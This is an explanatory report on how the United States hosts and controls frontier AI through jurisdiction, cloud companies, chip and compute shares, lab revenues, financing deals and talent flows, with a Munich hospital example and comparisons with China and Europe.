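# How the United States Controls Frontier AI Through Companies, Finance, Cloud Computing and Law

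## What does it mean for a country to host and control the AI frontier?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. A general-purpose model can write software, read a contract or summarize a patient's notes, whereas a narrower system might only spot fraudulent card payments. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models. Most of the leading labs are American, and their nearest rivals are Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90 percent.

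Most frontier AI companies are registered in the United States and most of their computers are located there, which makes it the main host country. Control is harder to establish, because the US government owns very little of this technology and has to work through companies with interests of their own.

### What there is to control

A model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computers can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, with Chinese companies now in the lead, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

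Compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that training and running a model require. It is much harder to hide or move than a model's weights, which fit on a few disks, because it consists of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given stock of chips at peak speed. The largest owners of data centers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Google is also a frontier lab, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from other companies.

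Descriptions of AI as "American" or "European" often fail to distinguish where a data center's computers are located, who owns them, who uses them, and whose law binds the owner. These often involve different countries. Canada has committed $2 billion to "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which is supposed to stay under Canadian control, but American cloud providers operate key facilities and are subject to American law, as Just Security pointed out. If a bank in Paris rents chips in Virginia, those chips are counted as American by location, even though their user is in France.

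Users may also have real choices while depending on someone else for the underlying technology. The US government has begun to offer partner countries help with sovereign AI built from American technology. According to Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), the partners decide how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure still come from the United States or remain under American control.

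Ownership of a data center can be ambiguous, since one company may own the building and another run the machines in it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and looked at their operators. An operator can keep records of what its customers do and enforce a government's rules on them, but a company that only owns the building usually cannot.

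### See, stop, direct

Control over AI consists of the abilities to see, stop and direct. Seeing means obtaining information, such as who uses a model and what they ask of it. Stopping means cutting off access to a model, a chip or a data center. Directing means compelling a company to act, for instance to build a version of its model for the army. A government may well have one of these abilities without the others. Stopping is probably the easiest to enforce, because an outsider can check whether a service is off. Directing needs the continued effort of engineers, who may disagree with the order and can resign.

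A lab can log requests to its model, suspend a customer and retrain the model to behave differently, all without government involvement. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article on rival technology blocs, calls the dominant firms "digital warlords" because they set the terms on which anyone else may use advanced AI. The label overstates their independence, since they have headquarters where governments can send them demands, but the companies do hold the power it describes. A government's power is its ability to make the companies use that control as it wants.

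The gap between hosting frontier AI and controlling it became public in February 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* reports that the Pentagon threatened to punish a refusal in one of two ways. It would either invoke the Defense Production Act, which in Froman's reading would let it effectively commandeer the model, or label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation no American company had ever received. Anthropic refused the day before the deadline because it would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

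Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, says a state is arguably not fully sovereign if a private firm can keep it from using a decisive military technology. He adds that citizens may not remain sovereign either if their government can use such models on them without restraint. The episode also shows that, in measuring control, even very heavy threats do not count as an ability to direct a company until the company complies or a court makes it comply.

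### On what grounds a state can give orders

A state needs jurisdiction, a recognized ground for applying its law, to give a company legally binding orders. Richardson and colleagues take their account of these grounds from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a standard American summary of the subject. Governments that claim authority over data centers most often rely on territory. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, so German police with a warrant can enter a building in Frankfurt whoever owns it. The principle also covers conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, so a state can claim authority over a foreign service that harms people inside its borders.

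Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American cloud company's nationality is therefore a jurisdictional hook, a fact that gives Washington a legal basis for regulating what the company does in Frankfurt. Under the protective principle, a state can also regulate acts abroad that threaten its security. Both the United States and China have drawn on nationality and the protective principle for laws that oblige their companies to hand over data stored in other countries. The American law is the CLOUD Act of 2018.

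The United States goes further and attaches rules to products, so under its export rules an American chip can remain subject to American law after it leaves the country. A dealer in Dubai who resells the chip to a buyer elsewhere may need a license from Washington, even though neither of them is American and the sale takes place outside the United States. This method works less well for a model served over the internet than for a chip, which has to be shipped, because the model's weights stay on the lab's computers and users receive only its answers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American doctrine had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of a US software service as an export until the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

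Several states can claim jurisdiction over the same machines at once, based on the machines' location, their operator or their users. Which state prevails depends, according to Richardson and colleagues, on enforcement power, company cooperation and international agreements. In practice, what a state can seize matters a great deal. An American lab has its executives, its bank accounts and most of its engineers in the United States. A German court can reach only what the lab has in Europe and the revenue it hopes to keep earning there.

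### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of how a commercial position becomes state power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. In their account, new members of a network tend to connect to nodes, such as banks or servers, that already have many ties, so a few nodes grow into hubs that the rest depend on. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but each hub falls under some government's jurisdiction, which gives that government leverage over everyone who has to use it. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for bargaining advantage.

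Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of using a hub. The panopticon effect is the ability to collect the information that flows through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the ability to limit or penalize others' use of the hub. These effects correspond to seeing and stopping. The theory has no counterpart to directing, because it is about what a state can do to outsiders, and the state's control over the hub itself is a condition for success.

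To meet that condition, a state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that can compel it to obey. Where several countries share the hubs, they may also have to cooperate.

Their main case is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT found it hard to resist because it kept a mirror copy of them in Virginia. This gave Washington a view of payments between banks. The United States and Europe together could also cut banks off from the network, as they did in 2012, when American pressure and a European regulation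 forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

American companies handled a huge share of the world's internet traffic, and the National Security Agency collected from it on a vast scale. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said, "This is a home game for us." But the US government largely refrained from cutting other countries off. It was committed to an open internet, which it thought served American interests, and it lacked the legal tools to make technology companies exclude others.

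Farrell and Newman call the two histories a plausibility probe, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it works. One detail fits the theory a little awkwardly. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks off SWIFT again and the European Union resisted, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway under threat of American sanctions. Cooperation between the states that share a hub sometimes seems unnecessary, provided one of them can threaten the hub strongly enough.

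AI services look like a further case, and Woodward and Rogoyski treat them as one. Users reach the technology through a small number of firms in one or two jurisdictions. Their requests to a model pass through the provider's servers and can contain far more than a payment message does, including whole documents. Washington also has the legal tool to use AI as a chokepoint, a tool it lacked for the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to require a license before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everybody.

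In AI, however, the hub is a handful of products and the cloud that serves them, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe. This changes why customers stay. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so it would gain nothing useful by leaving on its own. A hospital gets the same answers from a model whether or not other hospitals use it, so it can switch by itself if it finds a good enough substitute. It can also run an open-weight model on its own machines with no foreign provider involved, whereas nobody can download SWIFT.

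A chokepoint is weaker when good alternatives exist and switching to them is easy. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that such power depends on market share, switching costs, inventories and the time it takes to qualify or build a replacement. It describes the American position as "asymmetric interdependence, not complete autonomy", because American firms lead in chip design and cloud services but rely heavily on Asian factories.

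Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman give the example of the American decision to exclude the Chinese firm ZTE from global supply chains, which appears to have made Beijing rethink its reliance on foreign chips. *The Chokepoint Trap* (2026), an essay by Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan, takes this worry further. Farrell summarizes the essay in Programmable Mutter's *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, writing that each country that collects chokepoints for its own safety makes its rivals feel less safe, and they respond in kind.

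### A hospital in Munich

Suppose a hospital in Munich uses an American lab's model to draft letters to patients' family doctors. The lab serves the model from a data center in Frankfurt that a large American cloud company owns and operates. A Californian company designed the data center's chips, and a Taiwanese company made them. A Singaporean state fund owns a small stake in the lab. The entries below assume ordinary arrangements, which encryption or an unusual contract could change.

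| Link | Who could see, stop or direct |
|---|---|
| The hospital | German authorities could inspect its records, forbid it to use the model, or order it to use the model differently. |
| The lab and its model | The lab could read requests, close the account or alter the model; Washington could demand data or bar the service, and would find directing the lab harder. |
| The building in Frankfurt | German authorities could search it, seize machines or shut it down. |
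| The building's American owner | The owner could stop serving the lab; Washington could order it to do so, or to hand over data that it controls. |
| The chip designer in California | The designer or Washington could stop sales of further chips; neither would see the hospital's data by this route. |
| The chip factory in Taiwan | The manufacturer or Taiwan's government could stop new deliveries, and would see nothing of the hospital. |
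| The Singapore fund | It could see what the lab tells its investors and vote its shares, but could stop or direct nothing alone. |

Some of these links could affect the hospital much sooner than others. The lab could end the service within minutes, and the US government could force the lab to do so within days. A ban on chip sales would leave the machines in Frankfurt running, so the hospital might not notice until their owner needed replacements or wanted to expand.

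Germany can seize the computers on its soil, but that would probably not give the hospital a working model, since the lab could encrypt the weights and keep the keys in America. Territory therefore gives Germany strong power to stop the service but rather little to keep it running. If the hospital persuaded the lab to move to a German-owned data center, the US government would lose its leverage over the building's owner but keep its leverage over the lab. To avoid that as well, the hospital would have to change models, perhaps to an open-weight one on its own computers, and accept whatever the new model did less well. Even then, the chips would very likely still be an American design.

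## How much of frontier AI is in American hands?

The American share of frontier AI depends on what one counts. For compute alone, location, ownership and use each give a different figure.

### Where the chips are

About 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18 percent in the rest of the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026. Most public estimates of AI compute rely on data from Epoch, a research group. Its researchers could follow the chips through customs records because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, mounting each one with its memory so that it can go into a server, as 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Woodward and Rogoyski give the United States and China a larger combined share, 90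 percent, perhaps because their figure refers to frontier systems and not to all AI chips.

Customs records can include chips that their owners have not announced, but they are reliable only if shipments are declared accurately. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

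The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, splits the same estimate by year and shows the United States receiving 60 to 63 percent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger by number of chips, at 18 percent of the world total, than by compute, at about 10 percent. The average chip that went to China therefore had a little over half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

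An older, often quoted estimate puts the United States' share at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. It comes from a list of large computer clusters that Epoch AI had compiled by May 2025, which covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computers. The two estimates use different methods, so they don't show that China's share fell from 15 to 10 percent in about a year. A list can undercount a country's clusters and still overstate its share if it misses a larger fraction of the clusters elsewhere. The customs estimate is probably the better guide to location, because it doesn't require knowing about individual data centers.

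### Who owns them

At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total, mostly from chips it designed itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The full American share must be higher than the hyperscalers' share, because the five don't include CoreWeave, a cloud company, or xAI, the lab now owned by SpaceX. The two main xAI sites in Memphis alone would add nearly 3 percentage points.

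The researchers estimate these numbers by dividing the chip makers' sales among buyers, using company accounts, press reports and published analysis. Where they are unsure, they run a simulation many times with different plausible values and report the median. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists several limits of the method. The method counts a chip when the maker delivers it, which may be months before anyone switches it on. It also uses "ownership" loosely, since outside investors hold part of some data centers.

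China's share by ownership is half its share by location. The ownership figures exclude smuggled chips, which could explain most of the difference. Chinese companies' 5 percent share is about 1 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would bring China's share to between 8 and 9 percent.

The 71 percent figure is also going out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 13 million of which were added that year. At the same rate of growth, chip makers would sell more than 30 million in 2026, so the estimate would miss most of the compute in existence by the end of that year. Broadcom, which works with Google to make Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents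 of them in the third quarter. Google may not own all of these, because Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

H100-equivalents also have a weakness. They measure peak speed, but running a model also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. This could bias the national shares in either direction. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has little arithmetic power but plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may run models better than an H100. But the newest chips, most of which go to the United States, have improved more at running AI agents than at raw arithmetic.

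### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses data centers' power capacity to estimate how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic rent. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Given the likely mix of Nvidia chips, this comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar estimate.

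The other labs disclose less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for xAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be between about 1 million and 2.5 million. The medians add up to 6.1 million.

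The share of the world's compute this represents depends on how long new chips take to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

| World total | OpenAI's share | Share of all five labs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (every chip sold) | 9 percent | 31 percent |
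| 16 million (three months to install) | 11 percent | 38 percent |
| 12 million (six months to install) | 15 percent | 51 percent |

Epoch AI concluded that the five labs probably used less than half of the world's compute. This holds unless installation is slow. The labs' totals exclude the machines that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Those machines might add another 5 percent of the world total.

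All five labs belong to American companies, but their 38 percent share of compute is not the American share of use. American companies also use much of the remaining compute, for instance to choose which posts and advertisements Instagram shows. And the labs' share includes work for foreigners. When the hospital in Munich drafts a letter with an American model, the chips it uses count toward the lab's share.

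Counting compute by owner, location and user can give very different results, as Anthropic shows. At the end of 2025, much of its compute was on an Amazon campus in Indiana, which held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's own chips. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from its rival xAI. Anthropic barely appears in a ranking of owners, yet it used about 7 percent of the compute operating worldwide. A government that wanted to stop Anthropic from training models would need ownership data to identify the companies that could cut off Anthropic's compute, location data to determine whether its own police could enter the buildings, and usage data to see how much capacity was at stake.

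### Labs and computers that straddle borders

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts each country's positions in the AI supply chain both by where companies have their headquarters and by where the work takes place. Switzerland has nine positions by headquarters but only one by location of work, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by location of work.

Google DeepMind is based in London, but it is a division of Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) includes it among US-based developers. Counting it as British would move about a quarter of the five labs' compute from America to Britain. That would be misleading, because DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company, and Britain has only a marginal share of the world's large AI clusters. It makes more sense to count DeepMind's expertise as British, since many of the people who could build a model,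 or refuse to, live and work under British law.

American companies also run data centers abroad. A campus planned for Abu Dhabi is supposed to draw 5 gigawatts, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. G42, an Emirati company, is to build it, and several American companies are to help operate it, with 1 gigawatt intended for OpenAI. Chips there will count as Emirati by location and partly as American by use. The American share by location also includes foreign-owned machines, such as those that Nebius, a Dutch company, planned for New Jersey. The hyperscalers' 71 percent is a share by ownership and America's 72 percent is a share by location, so the two figures are less alike than they look. The ownership estimates don't track location, so it is hard to say how much American-owned compute is abroad.

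Chinese companies rent a lot of compute outside China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added these rentals to the chips inside the country and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the world total, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on the compute Chinese models need for training and use, gave nearly the same number. This agreement lends the result some support, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

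Chinese companies may rent about two-fifths of China's compute supply, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. That would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about as much as Chinese companies own by Epoch's count. In November 2026 Washington limited how much compute Chinese companies can rent without a license, but the rule doesn't apply to compute inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Malaysia to northern Virginia. If McGuire is right, the share of compute located in the United States will rise even as Chinese labs use more of the machines there.

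### Where the best models come from

The most capable AI models are American, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, ranked first among open-weight models on an index of cybersecurity skills in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The gap in general ability seems to be similar. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the American lead over China at about 6.5 months on Epoch's broader index, which combines many benchmarks. The institute calculated that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should have produced a lead of about 13 months. In its analysis, Chinese labs make up about half of that through distillation, the training of a model on a better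 model's answers.

Rankings based on users' preferences make the gap look smaller. On Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464. The 2.7 percent gap that Stanford's AI Index reported means little, because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. Under the usual formula, 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), voters would be expected to prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Many everyday questions are probably too easy to separate the two models, and the difference is clearer on hard tasks. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, was well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

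Another measure is the compute used to train each country's models. In a database of notable models that Poleg analyzed, the United States and China account for nearly all of it. However, there is little information on closed frontier models after early 2025, and these are the models that matter most for the comparison. The result also depends on how multinational models are counted. Poleg splits their compute equally among the countries involved, so if a model is listed as both British and American, each country is credited with half its compute.

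### Who earns the money

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* (张) lists the underlying figures. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI about $40 billion, a total of $105 billion. ByteDance was earning about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion. The six Chinese firms' earnings add up to $11 billion, or 10.5 percent of the two American firms' total.

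These are annualized figures, which companies and analysts usually calculate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so they can differ greatly from what a fast-growing company earns in a calendar year. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to their models and leave out other AI business. The American figures aren't quite comparable with each other either. Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys access through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price.

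A tenth compares two groups of companies, so it doesn't give America's share of the world market. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the revenue of the whole generative AI industry at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's $105 billion would be 60 percent of that. This share is probably somewhat too high, given Anthropic's bookkeeping and the industry's growth since June. The Information, a technology news site, put the two companies' share at 89 percent, but according to The Decoder its total covered only 34 startups, and so left out large companies such as Google.

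Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese models, because they are cheap. On one set of tests they cost 4 to 50 cents per task, compared with $2 to $4 for Anthropic's Claude, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). At those prices a Chinese lab could do as many tasks as Anthropic and earn a quarter as much or less. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, the Chinese share rose from about 20 percent in June 2025 to 48 percent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by the asset manager Evli. Their worldwide share is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models and large companies often buy directly from a lab. Still, Fortune (2026) found startups and Fortune 500 companies quietly adopting Chinese models to save money.

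The developer of an open-weight model may receive little of what users spend on it. Z.ai began selling access to GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter in August 2026 and released the weights at the same time. Within three weeks, 26 other companies were offering the model, eight of them at a lower price. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88 to 22 percent, while total use grew. American cloud companies can also sell access to Chinese models, and Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of what they earn from its models.

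## Why did the frontier gather in the United States?

Only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, and most of them are American. Rising costs explain why there are so few, but high costs keep out American firms as well as foreign ones. The concentration in the United States must therefore come from differences between countries in funding, cloud companies, researchers or policy.

### The price of staying at the frontier

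The compute used to train each frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, while training costs have grown 3.5 times a year. Fivefold annual growth would mean that a training run in 2026 takes about 15,000 times as much compute as one in 2020. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs were growing more slowly, at two to three times a year, but even at that rate, models would cost over $1 billion each by 2027.

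A lab also pays for experiments that never become products and for the computers that serve its customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that about $2.4 billion of this went to serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use. This spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It was $433 million in all of 2023.

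Training and research cost the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so only a lab with large sales can spread the expense. Mistral, a Paris company and Europe's best-known lab, was earning about $400 million a year in early 2026, when OpenAI was earning $25 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic's training and research in those six months cost about 15 times Mistral's yearly revenue. Governments would also struggle to cover these costs, since a one-gigawatt data center needs $38 billion up front and OpenAI alone planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

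None of this explains how the American lead began. In 2020 a frontier training run cost only millions of dollars, which many European companies could have afforded. Cost also doesn't shut out every lab that is content to follow. The Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier on about a tenth of the leading American labs' revenue. The question is why American companies kept paying as the cost of leading rose.

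### How cloud companies paid for the labs

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had data centers, business customers and large profits from other products before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Their income is still large. Amazon's operations, for example, generated $148.5 billion in cash in the year to March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), about seven times what private investors put into all European AI companies in 2025.

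The cloud companies used this wealth to buy into labs through an unusual kind of deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, obtained contracts and internal documents from three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud company invests in return for a stake or a right to future profits. The lab promises to spend much of this money on the investor's cloud, often at a discount. The FTC calls this "circular spending". The investor builds the data centers and sells the lab's models to its own customers, and the two share the revenue. If the lab succeeds, the investor's stake gains value and the lab needs still more computing.

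Such a deal can suit a cloud company better than an ordinary investor. Suppose the cloud company invests $4 billion, the lab spends all of it on the company's cloud, and providing that computing costs $2.5 billion. The cloud company has then spent a net $2.5 billion on shares priced at $4 billion, whereas a pension fund would have paid the full price. The advantage shrinks when compute is scarce, because the cloud company could have rented the machines to someone else. But scarcity also protects it if the lab fails. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

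Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud (ITPro, *Microsoft's $1bn OpenAI partnership underpinned with closer Azure ties*). Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for its sole use. By October 2024 it had invested $13.75 billion. OpenAI eventually needed more than one backer. By October 2025 it had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure (Axios, *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft*, 2025), far more than Microsoft would have wanted on its own books. That month OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, the right to supply OpenAI's computing before any rival could.

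OpenAI now pays Microsoft so much that Microsoft's original investments in the company look small. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft still has to pay for machines and electricity out of this revenue.

Anthropic took money from two cloud companies, which made it less dependent on either. By early 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $2.6 billion. In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google and at least $4 billion with Amazon, though the Amazon figure covers only the first half of Amazon's investment. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon later added $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and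 cloud within a decade. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum Anthropic must now pay, whether or not it uses the capacity, at $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The early investments mattered most when the labs had little revenue. Investment by the cloud companies could not fund all of the later commitments, so Anthropic has to meet them mainly from sales and new financing.

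The cloud explanation also fits China, the only other country with very large cloud companies of its own and the only other one with several labs close to the frontier. But two countries are limited evidence, and a foreign lab can rent American computers or take investment from an American cloud company. Deals with cloud companies therefore explain who finances and supplies the labs better than they explain why so many of the engineers work in San Francisco.

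The cloud companies offered AI labs access to thousands of businesses around the world that already had accounts with them. This was more useful to a lab than enthusiasm among the American public, which probably wasn't the decisive advantage. Stanford HAI puts generative AI use in the United States at 28.3 percent of the population, 24th in the world, compared with 61 percent in Singapore.

### Venture capital as cause and effect

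Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, expecting most of them to fail and a few to return many times the investment. Stanford HAI counts this money together with other private funding of AI companies.

| Region | Private AI investment, 2025 | Part for generative AI | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $163.6 billion | 1,953 |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 639 |
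| China | $12.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 161 |

Europe had a third as many newly funded AI companies as the United States but only 7 percent as much investment, and 2 percent as much in generative AI. Europe starts plenty of AI companies but lacks very large investments in a few of them. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $23.1 billion on compute in 2025, more than private investors put into all European AI companies combined.

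The Chinese figure understates national effort because it leaves out state money. Government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy, put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The table also omits what large companies such as Google and ByteDance spend on their own models.

Between 2013 and 2024, American AI companies attracted about 4 times as much private investment as Chinese ones and 17 times as much as British ones. In 2025, they attracted 23 times as much as Chinese companies and 48 times as much as British ones. Much of the present gap therefore opened after the American labs were already ahead, which suggests that investors were partly following success. But the earlier gap with Britain was large enough to have helped the American labs from the start.

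Some of the money comes from abroad. SoftBank of Japan led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025, and the Emirati fund MGX joined Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture. A lab that looks likely to win can raise money from other countries, including some that would have liked a frontier lab of their own.

### Researchers from abroad

Many of the people behind the American lead took their first degrees abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, about 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, 38 percent in China and 25 percent elsewhere. Many of those who came from abroad then earned doctorates at American universities. The sample misses engineers at secretive labs who rarely publish.

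Graduate schools bring many researchers to the country, and pay and access to computing power give them reasons to stay. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. This suggests that the concentration of money and compute helps attract talent, as well as resulting from it.

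Public research money helped produce the talent, but the results didn't stay in the country that paid for them. Canada supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks at the University of Toronto for years when the subject was unfashionable. In 2012, Hinton and two students built a system that far outperformed its rivals at recognizing images, and Google then bought their small company. American agencies also funded a great deal of AI research, but the findings were mostly open to anyone. Companies still needed money to use open research, so a well-funded American company could use Canadian work more easily than a Canadian company that lacked funding.

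### DeepMind and Mistral

Britain had a frontier lab before OpenAI existed. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and soon built one of the strongest research teams in the field. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Britain had the researchers, and no export control stopped it from buying chips, but it had no technology company able to make a comparable offer and then pay for years of research that brought in little revenue.

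DeepMind's accounts show that it needed an owner willing to cover large losses. In 2019 the lab lost about £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. Private investment in all British AI companies from 2013 to 2025 came to $34.1 billion, less than OpenAI raised in one funding round in 2025.

DeepMind's founders sold the company years before training runs cost billions, so they can't have needed to sell to cover compute bills. They chose a secure source of money and computers over repeated fundraising. The British government had little power to stop the sale, because its broad power to block takeovers on national security grounds came into force only in January 2022. If ministers had stopped it, Britain might have kept an independent DeepMind, though quite possibly a much smaller one.

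Mistral began in Paris in 2023, when rising costs were already obvious. Its three founders had worked for DeepMind and Meta, so American companies had helped train them without moving them to California. American venture funds led its early rounds, which weakens the idea that investors refuse to back a lab in Europe. In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion round. That was a very large sum for a European startup, but it would have covered about six weeks of OpenAI's compute spending that year.

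The histories of DeepMind and Mistral suggest that a shortage of talent is a poor explanation for Europe's position. DeepMind stayed in London after Google bought it and remained at the frontier. Mistral has stayed independent and has had to work with far less compute. The most obvious difference between them is how much money their backers have provided and how long those backers will wait for a return. But Mistral also started 13 years later, so the comparison can't show that it would have caught up if it had had Google's money.

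### Export rules, regulation and electricity

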